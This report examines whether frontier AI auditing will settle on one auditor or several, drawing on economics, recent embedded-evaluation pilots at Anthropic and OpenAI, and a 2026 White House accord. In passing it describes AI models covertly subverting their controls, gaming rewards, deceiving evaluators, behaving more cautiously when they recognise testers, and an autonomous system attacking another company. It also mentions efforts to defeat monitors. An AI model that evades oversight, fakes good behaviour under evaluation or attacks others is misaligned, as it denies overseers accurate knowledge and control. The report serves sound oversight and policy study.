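# Would frontier AI auditing end up with one auditor or several?

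## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. In a frontier AI audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks what the developer of such a system claims and does about safety and security. The practice is new, though some developers already give outside evaluators access under contracts whose terms are seldom public. Observers disagree about how many firms will end up doing these audits.

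Cost and reputation are reasons to expect a single auditor. The work needs rare specialists, secure premises and purpose-built tests, there are few clients to pay for them, and an audit is worth little unless outsiders trust the auditor. These conditions favour whoever came first. Several auditors might emerge instead because profitable fields tend to attract rivals, clients dislike depending on one supplier, and one organisation is unlikely to be the best at biology, hacking and machine learning.

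People often confuse how many auditors there will be with how many there should be. Someone might expect a single auditor and still object to it, because nobody would be in a position to catch its mistakes. Or they might expect five competing firms and worry about auditor shopping, where clients choose the auditor most likely to give them a favourable result.

### What a frontier AI audit covers

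This report relies on the definition of auditing that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they know the field and also have an interest in its growth. They say an auditor verifies the developer's own safety and security claims, and also judges its systems and practices against outside standards such as laws and industry best practice. Both jobs require deep access to non-public information, so probing a public chatbot does not count as an audit, though a researcher may learn a good deal from it. "Frontier" systems are those no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability.

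The auditor looks at four kinds of risk. Criminals or hostile states may misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks. The system may cause unintended harm. Thieves may steal the model or its users' data. And people may be harmed by interacting with the system, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

A single model test is much narrower. A tester gives one version of one model a set of tasks and records the results. Those results can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it. First, a developer has many models, and the tester may have seen only the best-behaved one. Second, engineers may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. Third, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request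 in one chat may still help when software splits the job into many small steps. Fourth, the public product may have strong defences while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are poorly protected. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards. Auditors therefore also examine the developer's computing hardware and its governance, including who can stop a release and whether staff follow the written rules.

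How much access the auditor needs depends on how sure the reader of the audit wants to be. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and describes the costs as having "very high uncertainty".

| Assurance level | Duration | Typical access | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
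| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings, decision records, interviews across departments | One or more accredited organisations, with subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, one of them leading | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

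The column on who audits matters most for the number of firms. At level 1, a single organisation could serve every developer. At level 4, several teams must check the same company with no shared dependencies, so a lone auditor could not meet the standard. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged only level 1 achievable immediately and level 4 infeasible for now, so the requirement for several teams remains a proposal.

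### Four economic terms

A fixed cost is one that stays the same however many clients an auditor serves. Examples include the costs of core staff, secure facilities and testing tools.

A sunk cost is money a firm spends to enter a trade and cannot recover when it leaves. The owner of a failed restaurant can sell the ovens but gets nothing back for the advertising. An auditor has both kinds of cost. If it closes, it can sublet its secure office but cannot recover what it spent over the years building a reputation. High sunk costs make a newcomer hesitate even where the profits look good, because it would lose that money if it failed.

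A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. For example, one set of water pipes under a street costs less than two. Concentration is the share of a market's sales made by its few largest firms. If three supermarkets sell nine-tenths of a town's groceries, its grocery market is highly concentrated.

A natural monopoly can have more than one firm. Suppose an auditor spends $10 million a year on fixed costs and another $1 million on each audit, and developers want ten audits a year. One firm can do them all for $20 million. Two firms would spend $30 million, because each needs its own staff and facilities, so this is a natural monopoly. But if developers pay $4 million per audit, two firms with five audits each would take in $20 million apiece against costs of $15 million, and both would profit. The second firm wastes $10 million a year from society's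 point of view, but it can stay in business unless competition pushes the price below $3 million. The example assumes that the tenth audit costs no more than the first. If a large firm has to bid higher and higher for scarce specialists, its cost advantage shrinks and may disappear.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that AI development is not a natural monopoly. They write about AI developers, who would be the auditors' clients, and an industry with several developers could still have only one auditor. Their conclusion still bears indirectly on auditing, because more developers at the frontier would mean more audits to spread fixed costs over, and so more room for a second audit firm. They also suggest that a little market power may be good for the AI industry, since the prospect of profit encourages innovation. The same might be true of an auditor that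 has to invent its own methods, but this is an analogy and would need its own evidence.

### Four ways the trade could settle

The simplest outcome is one auditor for everything. There could also be two to four general firms, each able to run a whole audit, or many firms with none dominant. The last possibility is specialists, with only one or two firms for each type of risk: cyber (can the model help a hacker?), biological (can it help someone make a pathogen?), alignment (does it pursue the goals its makers intended?) and security (can someone steal it?).

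Whether the specialist outcome looks competitive or monopolised depends on how broadly the market is defined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers spend $10 million a year on each of the four types of auditing, and that a different firm does all the work in each. If all frontier AI auditing is one market, each firm has a quarter of the sales, which looks like moderate competition. But if biological auditing is its own market, one firm has all the sales in it.

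The better description depends on how easily clients can substitute one audit for another and how easily auditors can switch between them. A developer that needs to know about pathogens cannot use a report on hacking, so for clients these are separate markets. The supply side is less clear. If the cyber firm could hire a few biologists and offer a credible biological audit within months, the biological firm would have to behave as though it had a rival. If that move took years and a large sunk investment, the biological firm would have a monopoly in a small market.

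AI auditing has developed as a field of specialists. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, Apollo Research concentrated on deception by AI systems, SecureBio on biological risk, and Transluce on methods that look inside the model. But audits can be divided by more than risk type. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* sorts them by whether the auditor examines the design of training, the terms of deployment, security, or the institutions that govern AI. A firm could be the only auditor in its category under one scheme and have three competitors under the other.

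Subcontracting also complicates the count. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and to bring in specialists where it lacks expertise. The markets for leads and for specialists could then develop differently. If there were a single lead with a dozen subcontractors, clients would face a monopoly even though specialists, such as biologists, competed for the work. Consumer product testing, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, already looks somewhat like this. A handful of large organisations dominate because they can use the same laboratories, field engineers and accreditations (formal recognition that a firm may perform a given kind of audit) for many products, while new firms appear every year to test something the large ones have neglected.

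### Three reasons for a sole auditor

There might be only one auditor because a single firm costs less, earns more trust, or is all the law allows. These monopolies look alike from outside, but what would bring in a second firm differs for each.

If cost is the reason for the monopoly, growth should end it. More developers, more frequent audits, higher fees, or testing tools made cheaper by better automation would let a second firm cover its fixed costs. A newcomer would probably start with one type of risk, which would cost less.

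If trust is the reason there is only one auditor, market growth by itself does little to bring in rivals. A rival may charge less and be just as competent but still win no clients, because investors, insurers and governments do not yet believe its reports. It could enter after a scandal at the established auditor, or with a reputation earned elsewhere, for instance in accounting or computer security.

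Trust also depends on how many clients an auditor has. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, an auditor's independence is usually considered at risk when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least ten to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within the 15% limit. There are few frontier developers, so dividing them between two auditors would make each auditor more dependent on each client. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or having auditors also work for clients outside the frontier. But developers may not want to share an auditor with their competitors, for fear that their secrets will leak.

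Legal privilege can also limit the market to one auditor. If a statute names one body, or a regulator accredits only one, rivals cannot enter while that rule stands, even if the market grows or a scandal occurs. Once the rule changes, they could enter quickly if capable firms were waiting. A developer can create a private version of this privilege by giving only one evaluator access to its systems, which closes its part of the market to others.

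One reason can also lead to another. If a regulator accredits only firms with a long record of frontier audits, the first firm's head start becomes a legal barrier to other firms. An observer who saw no new auditors enter the market might then wrongly blame costs.

### An early exchange on LessWrong

The argument about rival auditors predates most of the AI auditing industry. Around 2023, someone asked on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, whether evaluation teams competing for large technology companies' business would start a race to the bottom, with the more lenient teams winning more of the work. The person gave ARC Evals, which later became METR, as the model for such teams.

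The questioner imagined two situations. In one, a government requires a certificate before a company may train or release a model, and the company looks for an auditor that will pass it easily. In the other, companies want to find faults before the public does, and teams compete to find the most. The questioner thought this competition could still go wrong if the easiest faults to find are not the rare ones that could end in catastrophe.

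In one reply, the writer accepted that the danger was real and proposed two remedies. Someone could mix models with deliberately planted faults in with the real ones to see whether evaluators noticed. Evaluators could also work like insurers and owe the client a large sum for any fault they missed. The writer admitted that a doctored model might end up in use, and that nobody could collect on a policy after an existential disaster. The writer also pointed out that rival teams give up their advantage if they share their techniques, but leave everyone's tests weaker if they keep them secret.

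A different respondent found the race to the bottom plausible, and had earlier put the odds that a group with much less demanding standards would win out at about 10%. *How evals might or might not prevent catastrophic risks from AI* describes the scenario behind that estimate, in which the heads of the leading developers agree to work with one third-party evaluation group. In the bad version, the developers prefer a consulting firm with experience in other industries, adopt its weaker standards and consider the matter settled. The respondent added that other people seemed confident this would not happen, perhaps because so few groups were working on evaluations. That reason becomes weaker once the work pays well enough to attract outsiders.

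The remaining answer held that a single evaluation organisation is not a stable equilibrium. Its author saw no way to get everyone to coordinate on a monopoly and expected rival teams to develop better methods, so the task was to design incentives that made the competition good. The forecast is weaker than it looks, because a monopoly that comes from low costs or a head start needs no coordination, and the answer discusses neither possibility. The point about incentives is stronger, because competition favours lenient auditors when clients want a pass and thorough ones when clients want to know what an audit would find. A law that makes audits compulsory could therefore create enough business for several firms but also give clients a reason to choose the most lenient.

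Raemon (2019) had already made a general case for rival organisations in *Healthy Competition*, a post on the same forum, though not with auditing in mind. When only one group does a job, critics hold back for fear of damaging the cause along with the group, and the group feels little pressure to improve. Raemon allowed that some work, including research, benefits from having many clever people in one place. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors for similar reasons, since it would bring more variety in methods and avoid a single point of failure. They set no minimum number because that depends on how many clients, audits and qualified people there are.

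They also worry about leniency, and think that payment by insurers or regulators might reduce it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* instead proposes minimum training and credential requirements that no auditor could undercut. Public money may not solve the problem. Bova and colleagues (2024) model a government that cannot tell good auditing from bad, and warn that badly designed incentives can prevent a lasting market from forming.

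## Who audits frontier AI companies at the end of 2026, and what it costs to start

Much of the current demand for frontier AI audits comes from promises developers made in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He proposed that developers take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company and see more than the public or an ordinary tester can, so that outsiders could confirm a slowdown was real. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month the White House obtained a broader and looser pledge from six companies.

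### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the problems they reveal are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls separately. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

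The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Nobody has set a date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before any auditing had begun.

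In the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That wording would allow one firm to win all six contracts, or six firms to win one each. A sole auditor would need at least seven clients to meet even the looser of the independence limits that Brundage and colleagues mention, but would have only six. The short deadline probably helps firms that developers already know, because a newcomer can hardly pass a security review and negotiate access in four weeks.

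The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it has no definition of a qualified assessor or of independence, and no rules for conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, raises the concern that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm, and both companies would gain business from a rule that favoured established assessors. They are still right that the gap affects who can enter the market. Without a definition, any firm that a developer accepts can be an auditor, and a strict definition would exclude some of those firms.

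### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic had chosen its evaluator eleven days before the accord. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) names Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will red-team the models (attack them to find their weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff.

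Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area", though how much of that will pay for work at Anthropic is unknown. Accenture's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most demanding kind of audit would cost several million. Accenture may be planning for many clients, or for work that goes well beyond auditing. Either way, a smaller firm considering this market now knows it would face a rival with a very large budget.

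Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer money from a common pool or from government, neither of which exists yet.

There is no sign that Accenture has exclusive rights. Stanciuc calls it Anthropic's *first* embedded evaluator, which allows for others. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions an outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published it on 5 November, seven weeks after the Accenture announcement. So another evaluator could still assess Anthropic, though perhaps with less access than Faculty will have.

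### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI divided its embedded assessments among four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, in which a model covertly undermines the controls on itself or its successors. They will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether testers can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply unreleased models, training data, test results, records from its monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

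METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR will search for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will decide for itself what to look for within the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on an assessment of the monitors.

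Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model games its score instead of doing the task. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw written reasoning and a large number of old transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

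Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It will use its own software to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire will mainly be helping OpenAI improve its product.

| Client | Outside firm | What it examines | Staff and length | Who pays |
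|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Models, alignment and safeguards | Five-year investment plan | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Subversion in training, testing and internal use | Six people, four months | Unclear |
| OpenAI | METR | Bad behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Probably METR's donors |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Transluce, with computing, devices and workspace from OpenAI |
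| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inside of models during training | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | None apparently named by early December | | | |

The last row lists SpaceX rather than xAI because the White House's December statement uses that name for Elon Musk's company. These four companies are two-thirds of the signatories, so their choices could substantially change the mix of auditors.

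OpenAI's pilots give less access than Altman promised. In September he spoke of "employee-like access", which Transluce says it does not have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

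Apollo Research and Transluce also face limits on what they may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo and Transluce may both tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

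These terms are less restrictive than OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from the company's contracts with outside testers. A tester needed written approval before publishing, and the contract's terms were confidential. Now that Apollo and Transluce have described their conditions in public, a firm negotiating with Google or Meta can ask for terms at least as good.

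### Whether the four compete

For the moment, OpenAI's assessors mostly divide the work. METR covers one training run, Transluce covers the tests, Goodfire covers the inside of the model, and Apollo follows one kind of misbehaviour from training to everyday use inside the company. OpenAI set these boundaries itself. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time for it to fix problems before anyone publishes them. There is no evidence that the four assessors bid against one another.

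The auditors' work overlaps. Apollo and METR will both look for models that misbehave during training, and both will assess OpenAI's monitors. If Transluce finds that the tests miss some kind of deception, METR may find examples of it in the training records. Apollo and METR are the closest to being rivals, and either could probably do much of the other's job. Goodfire would be harder to replace, because its work depends on its own software and on a rarer skill.

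The division also differs from the one OpenAI used for GPT-5 in 2025, when it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. SecureBio supplied a virology test, and the firm Irregular assessed GPT-5. Specialists in biology and hacking cannot easily do each other's work. All four of the 2026 assessors study how models behave and how to monitor them, so OpenAI could move work between them more readily if one became expensive or difficult. Buyers in other trades often keep a second supplier for this reason, even when it costs more.

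None of the four assessors covers all of OpenAI's commitments under the accord. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting those commitments, but this first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, while the accord's controls also cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. OpenAI would need other assessors for the rest. If it wanted a single opinion on whether its controls work, it would also need someone to combine the findings, and none of the four seems to have that task. OpenAI still has no lead auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe. Accenture looks like the obvious candidate for that role at Anthropic.

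### Government testers and firms from neighbouring trades

Governments also test frontier models, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. OpenAI said in 2025 that it works with both. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a further, voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. The White House declined to publish the framework for that review (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

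A public tester could take work away from private auditors, most likely in areas such as biological weapons, where governments hold knowledge they will not share. It could also make private auditing easier by developing methods that anyone may use. But the federal review is secret, and insurers and business customers cannot rely on results they never see, so they still need a private auditor's report.

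Accountants and security assessors have shown interest in frontier AI auditing, but none has yet announced a contract with any of the six signatories. Duggan (2026), a risk consulting partner at EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, advises boards in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* on how to oversee AI more actively. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has gone further and launched a joint service with a company called AIUC. According to Desai, the service combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's data controls, with technical testing of AI agents that the assessor repeats every quarter.

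That service is for businesses that sell or use AI agents, and it is very different from finding out whether an unreleased model is deceiving its makers. But it lets accounting firms build up technical staff while other customers pay for them. Boards already know these firms, which have long practice in checking internal controls, and such checks are much of what the accord describes. The firms lack people who understand how models behave. Desai, whose own firm comes from the assurance side, accepts that neither kind of expertise qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Accenture has both kinds because it owns Faculty. An accounting firm could do the same by buying a specialist, or it could hire one as a subcontractor.

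### The dispute over evaluators' ties to developers

Accenture's position shows why people argue about auditors' independence. It will assess the safety of Anthropic's model Claude, but it also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a harsh report could hurt its own sales. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture made a similar arrangement with OpenAI the same month. The same objection would apply if OpenAI later hired Accenture as an auditor.

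Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. A firm of Accenture's size is also less likely than a small nonprofit to collapse if it loses one client. But size doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and Anthropic's preference for pooled or public money suggests that it sees the weakness of paying its evaluator directly.

Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement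 "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Keeping auditors away from the staff to protect their independence would therefore limit what they learn. Rotating the team would help prevent auditors from getting too close to the staff, but it would require more specialists, who are already scarce.

Evaluators differ in how they handle payment from AI companies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot and will describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. By 2025, METR's stated policy, stricter than most, was to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations and to rely on donations, though it accepted free computing credits and access to models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never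 depends on the result.

Refusing fees makes an evaluator's reports easier to believe, but extra work then brings in no extra income. If all six signatories asked METR for a full audit next year, it would have to persuade donors to pay for the additional staff, whereas a firm that charges fees can grow with demand. Donations also let an evaluator operate in a market too small to cover its costs, so there may be more evaluators today than developers' fees alone would support.

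### Staff, computing and premises

No auditor seems to have published a full account of what it cost to start, so the total has to be estimated from individual costs. Staff are probably the largest. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to answer one question. If each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads, which is an invented figure, the labour would cost $1 million. That matches the lower end of what Brundage and colleagues guess for an audit that gives moderate assurance.

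A full audit would need more people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. That may be too strict, since financial auditors do not employ a counterpart for every trader at a bank. But even if he is only partly right, an auditor needs a wide range of specialists before it can take its first client for a full audit, and must keep paying them between clients, while a firm that covers one topic can start with a handful.

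Developers want to hire the same people, and they have more money. Krywko lists the shortage of qualified staff among the field's main problems. A client may also try to buy a successful evaluator outright. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is over twice the minimum that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in five years, though part of the price would have been for technology, so it is not a measure of what evaluators earn. If Goodfire had accepted, there would have been one fewer outside assessor, even with no lack of demand for assessments.

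Working inside a developer reduces what an auditor must spend on computing and premises. OpenAI is covering the computing for Transluce's pilot and providing devices and a temporary workspace, and its protocols for the programme include a secure on-site environment. An evaluator that kept unreleased models on its own machines would have to protect them against well-funded thieves, which would be a large fixed cost for a small nonprofit. Embedding removes most of that cost but gives the auditor less control. OpenAI decides which models Transluce may use and must approve each member of its embedded team, and Transluce cannot take the secure environment to its next client.

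Some tests are too hard for outside assessors to run, however skilled they are. To find out how dangerous its freely downloadable model gpt-oss could become if misused, OpenAI trained the model to be as harmful as possible and measured the result. OpenAI said this required infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major AI companies, so it ran the experiment itself and asked outside assessors to review the method. They reviewed it over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final process in response. Reviewing costs much less than repeating the experiment, so small firms can take part, but it gives weaker assurance because the reviewers have to trust that OpenAI ran the tests as described.

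### The time it takes to win access

Money may matter less than time. Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, and had since worked with the company on training methods meant to prevent scheming. METR had assessed GPT-5 in 2025 and had recently tried to defeat OpenAI's monitors in a joint exercise. Each had done smaller jobs over a year or more before OpenAI let it look at training. An auditor mostly can't recover the staff time spent on those jobs by moving to another developer. The new developer might give some credit for the experience but would still want to vet the firm itself.

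Accenture, by contrast, already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and it became an embedded evaluator about nine months after the two companies expanded it. Other large suppliers to AI companies, including the accounting firms, could perhaps do the same. Their existing contracts would help them get the work but would also give critics a reason to doubt their independence. The specialists' route is slower but gives them a better claim to independence.

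OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually restrict people from moving straight between a company and its auditor. They protect independence but make it harder for a new auditor to recruit, because former employees of the developers are among the few people who know how frontier models are made.

### Automated testing

Software already does part of this work. Transluce offers a tool called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave, and Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Tools like these let a few people search through far more transcripts than they could read. They can also attract users outside the frontier companies, and paying customers would help cover the fixed cost of development. Chiodo complains that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. Automated reading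 weakens that complaint, though it can't replace the interviews he thinks matter most.

The tests have also become harder to build. Early language models answered questions, and testers marked the answers. Today's models use tools and work through long tasks, so the results also depend on the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. According to OpenAI, the harness can change how a model uses its tools and recovers from mistakes. An auditor with a poor harness may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Keeping a good harness up to date is a fixed cost that auditors face again with each new generation of models.

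Models can also adapt to the tester. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason at greater length and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. Running more automated tests does not help if a model behaves well in all of them because it has recognised who is asking.

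This is one reason evaluators now ask for more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the worst loss of control might happen inside the company, long before release. Its main example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says outside testers could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development than the final version they used to test. Apollo sells embedded evaluation, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. But METR and OpenAI have now agreed that METR should study a training run, so Apollo is not the only organisation acting on it.

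Automation has probably made each test cheaper, while the expected standard of an audit has risen. A small team with good software can start more cheaply than before if it chooses a narrow question. A new general auditor now needs people inside the developer, access to training records and the skill to judge the company's procedures, and software reduces only some of these costs. If these trends continue, more specialists than general auditors should enter the market. This could change if AI systems suddenly became better at auditing other AI systems, although the auditor might then depend on a model made by one of its clients.

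### When the pilots end

Five organisations have agreed to work inside two developers, and even if Goodfire is excluded, four are doing something close to an audit. So far, the first auditor to enter the field has not kept others out, at least for small and specialised jobs.

It is much less certain that these jobs will turn into a lasting market. Accenture is the only one of the five whose client has publicly said it will pay. Transluce is working for free and METR probably is too, so their presence is weak evidence that developers' fees could support several auditors. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment early that year but have not settled the details. Apollo Research's four months will probably end in the spring. Under the accord, OpenAI could then renew all four arrangements, keep one or two, or hand the whole task to a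 larger firm.

The four signatories that have yet to name an auditor may provide better evidence, and sooner. If they hire Accenture or METR, the early entrants' lead will start to look hard to overcome. If they choose firms with no record at OpenAI or Anthropic, that would suggest a newcomer can enter without years of preliminary work. Even then, the price they agree to pay will matter as much as which firms they choose, because a firm that enters at a loss may not stay.

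## Economic models of when a second auditor enters

A sole auditor could earn high profits for years without a second firm entering, even though high profits usually attract competitors. The second firm has to consider what it would earn after entering, when the two would share the clients and probably undercut each other's fees. For example, a sole auditor could make $150 million a year in a market where two would each lose $150 million.

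According to *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019), a market has room for n firms if each firm's operating profit would cover its fixed cost with n firms in the market but not with n + 1. An auditor's operating profit is what it earns from clients after paying for the work itself but before paying its fixed cost. Operating profit per firm falls as more firms enter, because they divide the work and usually charge less for it. A larger market therefore has room for more firms, while higher fixed costs and stronger price competition leave room for fewer.

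### Six clients and $600 million

Suppose six developers each spend $100 million a year on auditing, for a total, S, of $600 million. Each auditor has a fixed cost, F, of $60 million a year, including a year's share of its startup costs. These figures are invented and far above the fees Brundage and colleagues expect. But only the ratio of S to F matters here, so $6 million of total spending and a fixed cost of $600,000 would give the same number of firms.

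The answer also depends on how the auditors compete. Economists often start with the Cournot model, a case of moderate rivalry. Each firm decides how much work to take on, assuming its rivals won't change their plans, and fees settle at the level where clients buy all the work on offer. In the version used here, from *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991), identical firms sell identical services, and each unit of work costs a firm the same amount, c. Clients spend the same total whatever the fee, so if fees halve, they buy twice as much auditing.

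*Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001) shows that the fee in this model is c × N/(N − 1), where c is what the work costs each firm and N is the number of firms. Two firms charge twice their cost and keep half of their fees as margin. Three firms charge one and a half times their cost and keep a third of their fees. Each firm receives S/N in fees and keeps 1/N of that, so its operating profit is S/N². Firms can enter as long as S/N² is at least F, so N is the square root of S/F, rounded down.

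| Auditors | Fee, as a multiple of c | Operating profit of each | Left if F is $60 million | Left if F is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (the cap) | $450 million | $390 million | $150 million |
| 2 | 2 | $150 million | $90 million | −$150 million |
| 3 | 1.5 | $67 million | $7 million | −$233 million |
| 4 | 1.33 | $37.5 million | −$22.5 million | −$262.5 million |

With a fixed cost of $60 million, three auditors can survive, but a fourth would lose money. With a fixed cost of $300 million, only one can survive. It earns $150 million a year after all its costs, but a rival that understood the market would still not enter.

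The single-auditor row needs an extra assumption. If clients spent $600 million whatever the fee, a sole auditor would profit most by charging an enormous fee for almost no work. Sutton therefore assumes a fee above which clients buy nothing. The table sets that cap at four times c, so the auditor keeps three-quarters of the $600 million. A real developer would also have a limit, above which it would go without an outside audit or rely on government testers.

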